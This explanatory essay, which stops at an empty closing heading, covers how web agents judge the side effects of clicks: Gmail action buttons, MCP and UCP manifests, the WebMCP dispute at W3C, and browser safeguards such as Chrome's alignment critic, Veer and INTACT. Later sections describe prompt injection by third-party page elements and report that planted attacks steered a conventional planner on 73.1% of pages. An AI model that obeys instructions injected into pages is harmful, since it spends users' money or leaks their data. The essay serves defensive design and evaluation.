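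Lumar noted in July 2026 that no maker of agents had committed to using action markup to carry out actions. A restaurant gains little from publishing a `ReserveAction` until agents act on it, and agent makers gain little from supporting it until many restaurants publish one.

### Gmail's one-click buttons

Google has acted on this markup for years in Gmail, but only when it comes from approved senders. A business can put a schema.org action in an email, and Gmail shows it as a button in the inbox. Google's *Handle Action Requests* uses an expense report as its example. The email contains a `ConfirmAction` named "Approve Expense", the address of the service that handles approvals, and a description of John's $10.13 expense for office supplies. When the manager clicks the button, Google sends a POST request to that address with the text `confirmed=Approved`, so the manager never opens the expense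 system.

Google advises the service to check one token that proves the request is intended for it and another that stops an attacker from sending the same approval again. If the service replies with code 408, meaning the full request did not arrive in time, Google tries again later, as HTTP allows for a POST that never took effect. If the request fails permanently, Google tells the user to follow the other instructions in the email.

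Anyone can test a button by sending themselves an email. To show buttons to other people, a sender must register with Google and send it a real email from the sender's production servers. The sender must authenticate its emails so that nobody can forge its address, and must have sent Gmail users about a hundred or more emails a day for several weeks, with very few spam complaints. Google accepts buttons in transactional emails, such as receipts and approvals, but not in bulk promotions.

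Google also requires the label on an email button to be short and to match the page the button opens. It approves buttons that lead to another page for only a few uses, such as flight check-in and parcel tracking. Gmail removes the markup when someone forwards the email, so a button works only for the original recipients.

Google can't see the code that runs after the click any more than an agent can, so these rules don't establish that the service does what its label describes. Google relies instead on the sender's identity and past behavior. A company that emails thousands of customers has a reputation to lose if its "Approve Expense" button does something else. But a restaurant with twenty bookings a day doesn't send enough email to qualify. In Gmail, a person also reads the email and decides whether to click, a safeguard that an agent acting alone would lack.

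*Gmail Actions* (2017), a guide by the web agency Enovate, reported that Google had deprecated the review button that July and had warned that other types might change while schema.org was still standardising them. Google still supports the scheme, and its developer overview, *Unlock the power of your emails with schema.org*, lists both one-click buttons and buttons that open a page.

### What the manifests declare

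There are now several competing formats for a site's manifest. Some are not strictly files, because the agent gets the description by sending a request to a server.

| Format | Content | Endpoints | Inputs | Side effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| llms.txt | A list of pages worth reading, with short notes | None | None | None |
| OpenAPI | None | Each operation, with its address and HTTP method | Yes, in detail | The HTTP method and free text |
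| agents.json | None | Operations from an OpenAPI description, combined into sequences for a task | Yes | As in OpenAPI |
| NLWeb | Answers to questions about the site | An address that accepts questions | The question | None |
| MCP | Documents, if the server offers them | The server's tools | Yes, in detail | Optional hints, including "read-only" and "destructive", and free text |
| UCP | None | The shop's services, and which functions it supports, such as checkout | Yes, in the protocol's own definitions | Follow from the protocol's definition of each function |

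An MCP discovery file mainly helps an agent find the server, and the agent then asks the server for its list of tools. The Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP) is a shared format for shopping by agents. A shop that supports it publishes a profile at a standard address.

llms.txt is a text file that site owners write for language models. It can help an agent answer questions about a shop but not buy anything there. Search Engine Journal's *Your Store Is 'Agent-Ready' By Default* reports a similar objection that the writer Slobodan Manic makes to text-only copies of web pages for AI, which keep the description of a product and drop everything a visitor could press. He wants sites to "expose what can be done, make it callable, and report what happened".

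OpenAPI, a standard many companies use to document their web services, does much better. An agent that reads an OpenAPI description knows before it acts whether an operation uses GET, POST or DELETE, which it often can't tell from a web page. But "Save cart" and "Continue with cart" would both be POST operations, and the agent could tell them apart only from the free text in the description.

UCP itself defines what it means to complete a checkout, so shops don't have to describe it, and an agent's programmers can require the user's approval for that one function at every shop. This works because shops sell things in similar ways. A university's admissions office or a local council would need a protocol of its own, and until someone writes one, it can only use a general format such as MCP or OpenAPI.

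Large companies are backing the commerce protocols and MCP. Search Engine Journal's *Selling To AI* reports that Stripe and OpenAI launched Instant Checkout inside ChatGPT in September 2025, and that Google and Shopify presented the Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP) in January 2026. In April, Universal Commerce Protocol (2026) announced that Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, Salesforce and Stripe had joined the council that steers it, and claimed that the industry was "converging on UCP as the single open standard". But joining the council is weaker evidence of support than using the protocol. AI Central's *The Alexa Exception*, a newsletter article, reports that Amazon has since blocked shopping agents from ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and others from its own site.

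*Your Store Is 'Agent-Ready' By Default* examined 122 leading Shopify stores and found that 89 had an `agents.md` file, a text file with instructions for agents. Of these files, 83 were almost identical copies of a template that Shopify generates, and merchants had written only five. The same number of stores, 89, answered a standard request for a list of MCP tools. A platform can therefore give thousands of shops a working description at once, but these counts reflect Shopify's decision rather than the merchants' interest.

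The author called the tools as well as counting them, and Shopify's checkout worked. The stores had published how many days customers have to return goods, but only as ordinary text on a policy page, and an agent that asked for the information couldn't get it. The return rules are the part of the declaration that would help an agent decide whether a purchase is hard to undo.

On 8 and 9 September, W3C and GS1, the organisation behind the barcode, held a workshop in Zurich on e-commerce for people and AI agents. In its announcement, *Workshop*, W3C asked how shops could stay visible through MCP, UCP and similar protocols without forcing anyone into closed systems. According to the programme, also titled *Workshop* (2026), Google presented UCP, and Yoav Weiss of Shopify compared WebMCP in the browser with MCP on the server. Francesco Marinoni Moretto, an independent speaker, proposed a single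 root manifest at a standard address, because publishers already offer such descriptions under different names, with no shared convention. One group discussed the question "what's to stop an agent not using any of the protocols?"

Vaughn, who covered the workshop for the news site Forkast, wrote that it centred on a different failure, in which an agent searches, compares and pays without trouble but can't identify the exact product the user meant. Two GS1 employees from Belgium who attended told the trade magazine RetailDetail that even the large platforms were still exploring (*Lorsque l'agent IA fait ses achats*).

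### When the user has no page open

An agent can read a published description before it visits a site. If a user wants a restaurant that takes no deposit, the agent could compare twenty descriptions without opening the booking pages, provided the descriptions mention deposits. Researchers and consumer groups can read the same descriptions and keep copies. If a restaurant changes its refund rule after a customer has booked, an earlier copy shows the old rule. WebMCP tools are harder to archive because they exist only while a page is open. MCP servers fall between the two, since they can require a login before listing their tools.

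The clearest drawback is that the customer has to authorise the agent separately, because an MCP server that places orders for a particular customer can't rely on the browser's logged-in session. AI Central describes one attempt to standardise this step, the Personal Agent Protocol, which Meta and the software company Sierra published in October. It relies on OAuth, an existing standard that lets a user give one service access to an account at another without sharing the password.

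A separate login also lets the business give the agent less power than the customer has. Walmart announced an MCP server on 21 October that lets approved agents from ChatGPT, Gemini and Meta's Muse search its stock and check out. Customers will be able to give each agent a profile with a spending cap or require approval for every purchase, and the agent can't see their payment details. A spending cap limits the loss even when a tool's description is wrong. Signed payment mandates, which allow a user's authorisation to be verified, are another check that doesn't depend on the site's description. Biometric Update's *FIDO Alliance to start work on interoperable standards for agentic commerce* reports that Google is handing its protocol for these mandates to an industry standards body.

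When an agent books through a server, the user may also have no page on which to notice a wrong date. The agent can report what it did, but if it misunderstood the request, its report may repeat the mistake. The published description and the page can also disagree. If the page shows a deposit of £30 and the manifest still has £20, a user who sees only the page and an agent that reads only the manifest won't notice the difference. With WebMCP, the user and the agent have the same page open, so either can catch it.

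Le Hegaret (2026), in *W3C and the State of the Web in the AI Era*, doubts that MCP servers will ever be as numerous as websites. He notes that a year earlier many people expected agents to bypass the browser, but service providers have kept relying on websites because the browser already handles login, trust and the separation of one site from another. He considers it most important that the browser gives the human a place to step in. Le Hegaret directs W3C's technical strategy, so he has a professional interest in the browser, but his doubt about the number of MCP servers is hard to dispute where small sites are concerned.

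He also cites figures from the security company HUMAN, which found that 79% of agent visits in June 2026 were to product and search pages and only 2.3% to checkout and payment pages. So most of these visits were for reading, which a site can support with published content and no declared actions. The 2.3% figure probably understates purchases, because an order that goes through an MCP server doesn't load a checkout page. But a restaurant with a simple website and no developer can't offer an MCP server unless a platform supplies one, so a visiting agent will find only the booking page.

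## The case for improving HTML and ARIA instead

A restaurant that can't offer an MCP server still has a booking page, and its developer can already declare a good deal in that page's HTML. WebKit, the team that builds Safari's browser engine, thinks that if an agent can't work out how to use a page's controls, developers should make the markup clearer for everyone instead of writing separate tools for agents. How much this would help depends on what an agent can learn from a well-written form.

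### What a checkout form already declares

Suppose the online shop replaces its "Continue with cart" button with a short checkout form, for a customer whose card it has on file:

```html
<form method="post" action="/orders">
  <label for="email">Email for your receipt</label>
  <input id="email" name="email" type="email"
         autocomplete="email" required>

  <label for="postcode">Delivery postcode</label>
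  <input id="postcode" name="postcode"
         autocomplete="shipping postal-code" required>

  <label for="day">Delivery date</label>
  <input id="day" name="day" type="date"
         min="2026-12-01" required>

  <label for="code">Security code for card ending 4417</label>
  <input id="code" name="code" inputmode="numeric"
         autocomplete="cc-csc" required>

  <input type="hidden" name="capture" value="now">
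  <p id="total">Total: £74</p>
  <button aria-describedby="total">Continue</button>
</form>
```

| Markup | What the developer declares with it |
|---|---|
| `method="post"` | The request is not "safe" in HTTP's sense and may change something on the server |
| `action="/orders"` | The address that receives the data |
| `<label for="email">` | Which text names which box |
| `type="email"`, `type="date"` | The kind of value each box takes |
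| `autocomplete="shipping postal-code"` | The postcode is for the delivery address, not the billing address |
| `autocomplete="cc-csc"` | The box takes a payment card's security code |
| `required`, `min` | Which boxes the customer must fill in, and the earliest delivery date |
| `<button>` | A control to press, which submits the form unless the developer gives it another type |
| `aria-describedby="total"` | The text "Total: £74" describes the button |

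An agent can fill in this form without looking at the screen. The `autocomplete` values come from a fixed list in the HTML standard and mean the same thing on every site, whatever language the label is in. Browsers use them to fill in saved addresses and cards. Developers can also mark a control's state, for instance that a button is disabled or a box contains an invalid value. Browsers pass these states to the accessibility tree, so an agent doesn't have to guess them from a grey button or a red border.

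On a page like this, two of the tools that Google suggests for WebMCP would add little. An agent can fill in an HTML date box without `date_pick`, because the box's value is already text, such as `2026-12-04`. It can also tell a full name from a first or last name without `submit_application`, because `autocomplete` has the values `name`, `given-name` and `family-name`. Many sites don't use the browser's date box, though, because it can't show the price of each night or let a visitor select a whole week. On those sites, an agent still has to use a custom calendar with tiny cells.

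An agent can't tell from the form what happens after it presses "Continue". The server might place the order immediately or return a page headed "Check your order", and the HTML would be the same in both cases. The address `/orders` is a clue, but the developer can give an address any name. The hidden `capture` field may well mean that the shop charges the card at once, but only the shop's programmers know for sure, and the field isn't in the accessibility tree. An agent that reads the tree finds a button named "Continue" with the description "Total: £74", but can't tell whether £74 is the final price or whether the customer can cancel.

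An agent can't reliably identify a destructive action from a form's method either. HTTP has a DELETE method, but HTML forms support only GET, POST and `dialog`, which closes a dialog box without sending anything. A form that permanently deletes an account therefore normally uses POST, as does a form that posts a comment.

The best clue that a payment is near is a box for the card's security code, since shops rarely ask for it earlier. But a hotel may ask for card details just to hold a room, and the shop's original "Continue with cart" button charged a stored card without asking for any. An agent that relied on card boxes to detect purchases would stop unnecessarily at the hotel and miss the charge at the shop.

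The developer could fix all this with one sentence beside the button: "This places your order and charges £74 to the card ending 4417. You can cancel within an hour." If the developer links the sentence to the button with `aria-describedby`, a screen reader can read it out and an agent can find it in the accessibility tree. Like a WebMCP description, this is free text that the developer may forget to write. But customers read it too, so they are likely to complain if it's wrong.

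### WebKit's objection

WebKit formally opposed WebMCP on 11 June 2026. Writing for the team, Mike Wyrzykowski argued that if an agent finds a site's actions hard to use, "that is a gap in the page's own semantics" (quoted in Grigsby, 2026, *Improvements to Web for AI Should Benefit All Users*). In other words, the markup doesn't express clearly enough what the page's controls are. He wants to close such gaps in HTML and ARIA so that users, assistive technology and agents all benefit.

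He also doubts that tools would make agents reliable. In the passage quoted in hidde.blog's *Agents and closing gaps with existing semantics*, he points out that the agent still has to choose a tool by its name and description, both written in ordinary, ambiguous language. According to WebMCP's own specification, there is "no guarantee that a WebMCP tool's declared intent matches its actual behavior". This is a serious weakness, but ARIA shares it. A developer can give a delete button the accessible name "Save", and the browser will put "Save" in the accessibility tree without checking what the button does.

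WebKit's deeper objection is that sites should not give agents special treatment. Wyrzykowski considers an agent to be in effect assistive technology, which should operate a site as its user would. He objects to the proposal's statement that WebMCP is not designed for accessibility technology to read. He thinks this would give agents a fuller description of a page's actions than people who use a keyboard or a screen reader get.

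The comparison with assistive technology fits best when the agent is finding and filling in controls, and less well when an action has consequences. A screen reader reads out "Continue", and the customer decides whether to press it. An agent often makes that decision itself, so it needs more information about the button than a screen reader does.

Grigsby would like W3C to adopt a softened version of WebKit's sentence as a design principle, so that standards groups would try HTML and ARIA before considering agent-only solutions. He also cites a W3C principle that ranks the needs of users above those of web developers, browser makers and specification writers. The ranking doesn't include agents. Another of his examples is a proposed file in which each domain would state its identity to AI models. He notes that people also have trouble telling which sites are legitimate, and a solution that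 only machines can read wouldn't help them.

### A second description and the first

WebKit objects to describing a page's actions "a second time". The practical worry is that developers will maintain the second description and neglect the first. *WebMCP's open question, answered from accessibility* (2026) illustrates this with the specification's own example, a tool named `addToCart` that calls the shop's server directly without using the page. If the visible "Add to cart" button doesn't work with a keyboard, adding the tool doesn't fix it. But agents can now buy things, so the shop has one less sign that anything is broken. The essay compares this with the separate "accessible versions" that some sites once offered, which deteriorated when developers stopped treating them as the main site.

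*Concerns about coherent user-agent experience*, a post in a public discussion of WebMCP, makes a similar point from its author's experience in web accessibility. Even developers who want to help disabled visitors neglect them, because testing with a screen reader is awkward for a sighted person. Testing what an agent does with a tool isn't easy either, so the author expects developers to neglect tools too unless WebMCP ties them to native HTML.

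Google responded by asking WebKit whether WebMCP would be acceptable if it consisted only of the form-based version, and if not, what changes short of removing the JavaScript version would make it acceptable. *WebMCP's open question, answered from accessibility* argues that a form-based tool can't drift from the page "because it is the page". This is true of the inputs, which the browser takes from the form. But the developer writes the tool's description in a separate attribute, `tooldescription`, which can go out of date if the shop changes its cancellation period from an hour to ten minutes.

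The essay nevertheless concludes that forms are not enough. The accessibility tree can show an agent that a page has a box for the departure airport, a date picker and a counter for passengers. It can't represent a whole request, such as an August trip from Berlin to Amsterdam for an adult with two infants, as one action, because no single control on the page does all of that. The essay also mentions an assistant described by Léonie Watson, who chairs W3C's board and uses a screen reader. It lets her search for clothes, ask about them and fill her basket by voice, and it is close to the only way she has had to shop for clothes independently.

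The essay proposes keeping this benefit, without letting the page get worse, by requiring every tool to correspond to a real control that assistive technology can reach. It acknowledges that a program could check that the control exists but not whether it is any good. The rule would also be awkward for tools that combine many controls into one action.

### Keeping text for agents out of the accessibility tree

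If ARIA is the right place for improvements, developers could try to put the information from WebMCP's tools into the accessibility tree. Issue 91 in the WebMCP repository concerns this overlap between WebMCP and ARIA. Matthew Atkinson, a member of the W3C's Technical Architecture Group (TAG), raised it in June and said he could see both sides, but he warned that people were already filling ARIA attributes with text for agents, according to the TAG.

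Atkinson also belongs to W3C's accessibility architecture group (APA), which discussed the question on 8 July. W3C's *APA Weekly Teleconference* (2026) records his draft comment that the tree should not contain WebMCP-style information, because it has a different purpose and sites could abuse it. The chair agreed that the tree should describe only the user interface. One member, Fazio, wondered whether the extra information might make accessibility add-ons more useful and asked for a comparison of what agents would gain and what the tree would lose.

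For example, a developer who wants to help agents could name the checkout button "Continue. AI agents: use only after update_cart." A blind customer would then hear all of this each time their screen reader reached the button.

The accessibility group's position limits what WebKit's proposal can achieve. Developers can close a gap in ARIA if the missing information describes the interface and also helps people. "This places your order" meets both conditions, but an instruction about the sequence in which to call tools doesn't. Information that only an agent needs would have to go elsewhere or be left out.

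Another member, PaulG, raised the opposite problem, that WebMCP may give agents abilities that people lack. He asked whether users of assistive technology would learn that a page has extra functions and that they might need to turn on an agent to use them. Some people will not want to turn one on, for privacy or security reasons.

### Google's reply

On 6 August, Farolino (2026) replied in a comment on the TAG's review that the most common objection to WebMCP was that it gives agents a direct route to a site's code instead of adding "more HTML semantics". He asked that, if the TAG intended to reject the proposal for this reason, it provide evidence that better markup would be enough.

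Farolino mainly argues that companies working separately have arrived at the same design. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all use MCP to give models named tools. Even Apple, whose browser team opposes WebMCP, has Siri operate Mac apps through App Intents, a system in which developers declare an app's actions in code. Mac apps have a reputation for good accessibility, so Apple could have had Siri use the accessibility tree if a good one were all an agent needed. Farolino adds that Microsoft and Google found WebMCP gave users a far better experience than clicking, and he cites tests by other developers in which tools were several times cheaper and faster.

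The example of Apple is the hardest for WebKit to answer, but it doesn't settle the question for websites. A user chooses to install an app, whereas an agent may reach a website through a search result. The other examples show that companies prefer tools to clicking through pages as they are now, but not how well an agent would do on pages that developers had improved as WebKit suggests. Farolino asks his critics for that evidence but offers no comparison of his own.

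He also reports that sites in Chrome's trial had registered JavaScript tools about 172 million times and form-based tools only about 20,000 times, which he takes as a sign that developers want the JavaScript version. But a page registers its tools again whenever it loads, so one platform that adds tools to all its shops can account for millions of registrations. The minutes of a call with the TAG the day before give his figure for the form-based version as "a couple million", so one of the two numbers is wrong. Marcos Cáceres, the TAG member who has criticised WebMCP most sharply, gave a simpler explanation in September, that JavaScript developers will use a JavaScript interface if somebody gives them one.

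Yoav Weiss of Shopify defended the JavaScript version on practical grounds. Shopify's tools suit shops, and other kinds of site would need quite different ones. He doesn't see how a standards body could define an HTML element for every such tool in advance, and he thinks defining elements for even the common ones would take years. He compares the demand for more HTML semantics to asking why the web needs JavaScript at all.

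Idan Levin, whose company has published a benchmark in favour of WebMCP, argued that the two approaches would end up in the same place. If HTML could express an action's name, inputs, outputs, side effects and how to invoke it, it would contain a set of tools, in his view a less secure and more expensive one. Levin is probably right that the approaches would converge, but the HTML version would have the advantage of attaching the declaration to a control that people also see and use, which is what the accessibility groups are asking for.

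Cáceres pointed to a smaller drawback of the JavaScript version. In an example that another TAG member had shown at a developer meetup, the instructions for the model contained limits that belonged in HTML as `min` and `max`. A browser enforces those attributes for people too, as it does with the delivery date in the checkout form, whereas a limit that exists only in a tool's description has no effect when a person fills in the form.

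### Whether the security problems belong to WebMCP

The TAG and WebMCP's proponents also disagree about who should deal with the security risks. At the August call, Farolino said that many of the possible attacks his team had worked through with W3C's security group concerned AI agents in general. A careless agent could type a customer's social security number into a pizza shop's form whether or not the shop had registered any tools. No browser interface could stop an agent from reading a user's email and entering personal details on the wrong site, so he wants agent makers and browsers to deal with this separately from WebMCP. If the TAG tied these problems to WebMCP and the proposal then failed, the problems would remain. The Decoder's *Google's WebMCP moves the web closer to becoming a structured database* reports that a Google developer, Andre Cipriani Bandarra, had already taken this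 view of prompt injection in February, saying that the defence was up to the agent.

Atkinson accepted part of this argument, but he thought W3C would introduce AI agents into the web platform by standardising WebMCP, and that doing so before anyone had solved the known problems would make matters worse. Sarah Drasner, who supports the proposal, replied that agents already read pages and already fall for injected instructions, so the fair comparison is between today's web with and without WebMCP. Lola Odelola, who chaired the call, answered that W3C shouldn't standardise a practice just because the industry has adopted it, and that users' safety comes before developers' convenience.

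Farolino's distinction holds for an agent that mixes up personal details. It works less well for tool descriptions, which a site writes for the model and the user normally never sees. Moving this text to ARIA wouldn't remove the risk, since sighted users don't see an `aria-label` either. The safest place for a declaration is the visible page, where the user has a chance to notice something odd. Odelola also reports that Nick Doty, who chairs W3C's privacy specialists, opened an issue in WebMCP's repository about privacy and security risks for which the proposal offers no mitigation.

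### Mozilla and the TAG review

Mozilla, which makes Firefox, has taken a softer position than WebKit. In mid-June, one of its reviewers proposed the label "neutral", which Mozilla uses when it isn't convinced of a proposal's merits but sees no significant downside. The reviewer was willing to look again once there was evidence of how sites use WebMCP. On 25 June, according to W3C, Mozilla's Ben VanderSloot told the WebMCP group that Mozilla had no strong opinion about which W3C group should do the work, though he thought it made sense for the work to advance beyond the community group.

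By August, Farolino had gone further, writing that Mozilla agreed agents need something beyond HTML semantics and supported the JavaScript version in particular, though it wanted changes. This is a proponent's account of another company's view. On 9 October he wrote that his team was still making the changes needed to gain Mozilla's support, and he asked the TAG to wait for Mozilla's updated position before publishing its own.

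Cáceres (2026) opened the TAG's review on 10 June. He wanted a quick answer because someone had proposed adding WebMCP to the charter of a W3C working group, which could turn it into a standard. Cáceres, who had also contributed to WebKit's position, told his colleagues that the proposal might affect the web's architecture more than anything he had seen. The WebMCP group may have expected a friendlier reception. According to W3C, the group had decided to continue with a high-level interface "as per the TAG guidance" after talks with the TAG at W3C's annual conference in November 2025.

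The reviewers soon disagreed. Christian Liebel liked the proposal and thought its design suited web developers. Others asked why the group hadn't started with the form-based version, since W3C usually introduces a simple declarative feature first and adds JavaScript for harder cases later. In September, one member defended the reverse order, in which developers first experiment in JavaScript and W3C then adds the successful patterns to HTML. Atkinson replied that the accessibility group had asked for the opposite because it feared the web would fragment. Liebel recommended that the TAG report that it had no consensus and list the arguments.

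In October the members debated what to call the result, considering "proceed with caution" and "concerns, not blocking". They were wary of the existing label "satisfied with concerns" because a group in an earlier review had noticed "satisfied" and ignored the rest.

On 26 October, Liebel posted the TAG's thinking so far and marked it as "not a resolution comment". The TAG sees value in WebMCP because agents that click through pages can be slow and unreliable, but it is concerned that agents will get a description of the page that people and screen readers can't reach, and that some sites will eventually stop working for people at all. Some members also think that WebMCP removes a reason to write good HTML, and want the group to finish the form-based version before browsers ship the JavaScript one. Liebel noted that markup has an advantage when a small model has to understand a tool's description,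 because a form-based tool can carry the language of its own part of the page, while a JavaScript tool carries only the language of the whole page.

The TAG plans to publish a separate document on agents that browse the web. It put off finishing the WebMCP review to take Mozilla's updated position and the annual conference into account. As of 24 November, the review had no outcome, and Liebel's comment was the last entry in the public record.

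### Whether markup could describe side effects

Most of this dispute is about how an agent finds the right control and enters the right data, and good markup already works well for both. HTML and ARIA can describe side effects only when they happen in the browser. The attribute `aria-haspopup="dialog"` means a button opens a dialog box, `aria-expanded` means a button shows or hides something, and `download` means a link saves a file. ARIA has no equivalent for "charges a card" or "can't be undone", because its purpose is to describe the interface, not what happens on a server or in a warehouse.

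HTML would need something new to express side effects. For example, an attribute on the checkout button could mark it as making a purchase. Browsers could then display a standard symbol beside the button, screen readers could announce the purchase, and agents could ask the customer before pressing the button. This would meet the accessibility group's condition, since the information would help everyone. It would also largely avoid Weiss's objection, because although he is right that nobody can list in advance every action a site might offer, the list of side effects a customer would want to know about is much shorter, with payments, deletions and messages to other people near the top. A developer could still leave the attribute out or set it wrongly.

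No such attribute exists, so for now the JavaScript version of WebMCP gives developers a better way to mark side effects than HTML does. Its consequential hint is only a yes or no, but an agent's programmers can write a rule for it. The form-based version, which comes closest to what WebKit wants, lacks that hint. A shop that uses it has to describe the £74 charge in `tooldescription`, an attribute that customers never see.

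## The case for leaving the judgement to the agent and the browser

Tools, manifests and clearer markup all require the people who run a site to add something to it. The alternative is to work with the page the site already provides for people. The agent's model can read that page and predict what a click will do, or the browser can work out facts about the page and pass them to the agent.

### A page on every site

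Few sites publish descriptions of their services for agents. Jesus and Morrison, in *Introducing the Agent Readiness score. Is your site agent-ready?*, report a 2026 scan by their employer, Cloudflare, of the 200,000 most visited domains. The scan left out domains an agent would have no reason to use, such as advertising servers. Fewer than 15 sites had either of two new files that list a site's services for machines, the MCP Server Card and the API Catalog. The number has probably grown since, but it would have to be far larger before an agent could count on finding either file.

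Even a willing site owner can't describe everything on the page. Iqbal cites figures that third parties appear on 92% of web pages, and that the median site among the top thousand includes 66 of them. Their scripts add and change elements while the page loads, and the owner doesn't control what they write or always know what it is. On one real page, Iqbal found a "Buy Now" button that an advertiser's script had placed in the site's own document. A description the owner wrote in advance would not have mentioned it.

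Businesses also have a strong reason to keep the screen usable. If customers can't find the checkout button, the shop loses sales that day, and if the price is wrong, somebody complains. A mistake in a manifest can last for months because hardly anyone reads it. The user can also check the agent's work by looking at the same page.

Zhu and Cai note that screen-based agents can use even old and proprietary software that nobody will ever adapt for agents. But the effect of a click then depends on the layout, the timing, which window is active, and settings the program doesn't display. Screen-based agents succeed far more often than in their first benchmarks, though they can still misjudge any of these.

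### A model that judges from the page

The simplest approach is to ask a model what a click is likely to do. Some developers train a separate classifier for this, such as *WebGuard* (2025), which rates how serious and reversible a proposed click would be from a screenshot.

The page often doesn't show whether a click is the last step. *MobileGrail* (2026), a safety check for agents that operate phone apps, gives the example of a "Delete link" button that opens a confirmation box and a "Share" button that, once a recipient is chosen, shares the item at once. A check that waits for a confirmation box will come too late for "Share". The paper therefore doesn't penalise the check for stopping the agent at "Delete link", even though another screen would have followed. This is sensible for ambiguous buttons, but it interrupts the user for some clicks that would have changed nothing.

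A click can also have a bad result because of something that happened earlier. Yang, Cheng and Xie (2026), in *Before Acting, Change the State*, describe a shop that adds a warranty to the cart without being asked. The user wants the goods, so "Checkout" is the right button, but pressing it now buys the warranty too. Their system, Veer, runs alongside an agent and deals with such cases in four steps:

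1. It works out from the user's request what the user has authorised. Nothing on the page can add to this.
2. It keeps a record of options and settings from earlier pages that could affect the result.
3. Before each click, it predicts the consequences and compares them with what the user authorised.
4. If the click would do something extra, it plans how to remove the cause, such as the warranty, carries out the plan while checking each step, and hands control back to the agent.

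Veer has no access to the site's server or internal data. Yang and colleagues tested it on TrickyArena, a set of test websites with *deceptive designs* (also called dark patterns), which steer people into choices they wouldn't otherwise make. On tasks with one such design each, the agent completed the task without falling for the design 60.2% of the time alone and 85.2% of the time with Veer. Removing the cause of bad clicks mattered more than detecting them. When the researchers changed Veer so that it only blocked bad clicks, the share of tasks completed fell from 86.4% to 51.1%.

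Veer is good evidence that a model can predict many consequences without the site's help. But the model can only use what the site displays at some point. An agent can find a warranty in the cart if it looks, but it can't see a rule that the shop keeps only on its server.

Google combines a model's judgement with fixed rules in Chrome's own agent. Parker (2025) explains in *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* that the agent must get the user's confirmation before it opens certain sensitive sites, such as banks, which Chrome looks up on a list, and before it signs in with a saved password. For purchases, payments and messages, Parker promises only that the agent "will try to pause", and adds that the team is still improving its classifiers for unclear cases. Chrome has no list of every button that spends money, so it relies on judgement for those.

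Chrome also has a second model, the User Alignment Critic, that checks each proposed action against the user's goal. It receives a summary of the action but not the page, so text on the page can't mislead it directly. This makes it good at catching an agent that has strayed from its task, but it is probably worse at telling whether a "Continue" button charges a card, because the clues are on the page.

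### What the browser can work out: INTACT

Iqbal assumes that an attacker can persuade a model to follow any instruction it reads, and asks how the software around the model can limit the damage. His system, INTACT, relies on facts that the browser already has or can record, and runs on an ordinary copy of Chromium, the open-source browser that Chrome is built on.

INTACT begins by finding out who created each element. Browsers treat everything in a page's main document as the site's own, even if another company's script put it there. Before the page's scripts run, INTACT loads a small program that records which script creates or changes each element. Iqbal tested this on the home pages of 1,270 websites in September 2026. On average, the browser's method attributed 10% of a page's elements to third parties, and INTACT attributed 22.7%. The browser's method missed 58.7% of the third-party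 elements, and 92.2% of those that could submit a form. Chrome's agent hides frames from unrelated sites, but it still treats an element that a third-party script writes into the main document as the site's own.

Next, INTACT works out what each element can do. It applies 76 rules based on the HTML and ARIA standards, plus 14 that adjust the result, so that text inside a link can be clicked and a disabled button can't. The rules cover both what an agent can do with an element, such as click or type, and what may happen in the browser as a result. INTACT sorts these effects by whether anyone can undo them:

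| Class | Examples | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Local change | Choosing an option, altering text on the page | The browser can restore what was there before |
| External effect | Sending a request, handing a link to another program | Nobody can recall a request once the browser has sent it |
| Undetermined | Submitting a form, running a script | The result could be anything from closing a box to sending data |

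INTACT still depends on the site's developer to label custom elements. These are elements that the site defines itself, and only a script determines what they do. INTACT blocks the agent from clicking one unless the developer has given it an ARIA role such as "button". On a site with poor markup, the agent therefore can't use controls that work for people.

INTACT then shows the page to the model one element at a time. Because a page can have thousands of elements, it first splits the page into pieces of about 1,500 characters, has the model choose the most useful piece for the task, and goes through that piece in order. For each element, the model receives the user's request, that element's own code, the list of steps chosen so far, and whether the element is in a form, but not the text of any other element. In Iqbal's example, the task is to search Sam's Club, an American retailer, for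 paper towels. When the model reaches a button labelled "Search", the list already includes typing into a box two elements back in the same form, so the model chooses to click. INTACT's own code ties the click to that button, so the model can't direct it to another element.

Finally, INTACT carries out the plan, but only within the limits it worked out earlier. If the model decides to click a heading that isn't part of a link or button, INTACT rejects the step. It also asks the user before it acts on any element that a third party created or changed.

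### How well INTACT worked

To test INTACT, Iqbal planted one attack on each of 1,091 real pages. He simulated an agent that an attacker had already persuaded by telling the model to obey instructions it found on the page. He compared INTACT with a conventional planner, which reads the whole page at once. The conventional planner followed the attack on 73.1% of the pages. With INTACT, 12.8% of the attacks added a step to the plan, and INTACT would have asked the user before taking each of those steps. Protection in those cases therefore depends on the user reading the question before agreeing.

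Users are more likely to read such questions if they are rare. On 979 of the 1,091 ordinary tasks, INTACT would not have asked about any third-party element. On 58 of the other 112, the element belonged to a company that runs cookie notices, and on 22 it belonged to the site itself but was stored under a different domain name. Only 32 involved an embedded service such as a calendar or video player.

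Iqbal estimates that showing the model one element at a time disrupts 3.7% of tasks. That is the share (40 tasks) on which a model judged only the conventional planner's plan adequate, without either plan being carried out. The judge was the same model that had made the plans, and it was often unsure. It reached a verdict on both plans for only 611 tasks, and 40 is about 6.5% of those. INTACT also can't compare elements with each other, so it isn't suited to finding the cheapest of several flights.

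INTACT took a median of 83 seconds to plan a task, compared with 2.5 seconds for the conventional planner, and the cost was just under half a cent, compared with about a fifth of a cent. Iqbal calculates that running many of the model's decisions in parallel would cut the time to about 12.5 seconds, but he hasn't built that version.

### Why INTACT needs an honest site

INTACT protects users from third parties. Iqbal assumes that the first party, the site the user is visiting, is honest and not controlled by an attacker. INTACT can establish that the shop itself made the "Continue" button and can stop an advertiser's text from steering the agent towards it, but it can't determine whether the shop is trustworthy.

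INTACT doesn't identify consequential actions on an honest site. "Save cart" and "Continue with cart" are both the shop's own buttons, so INTACT would press either without asking. Iqbal leaves another part of the agent to decide whether a request is a purchase, because the browser can observe only that a request was sent. INTACT could instead ask before every external effect, but even following an ordinary link sends a request that can't be taken back. In Iqbal's test, about 48% of planned steps on ordinary tasks had external effects. Users who had to approve half of an agent's steps would soon stop reading the questions.

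INTACT's questions about third parties sometimes catch a payment, because INTACT asks before typing card details into a payment company's frame. But like an agent that looks for boxes for card details, it would miss the charge at a shop that already has the customer's card on file.

A browser could add more facts to INTACT's list, such as that a button sends data to `/orders` or, if the page shows one, that the site has a stored payment card for this user. It still couldn't detect what the shop's server does with the data, so at best it could make a good guess based on what other shops do.

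### The site draws the screen too

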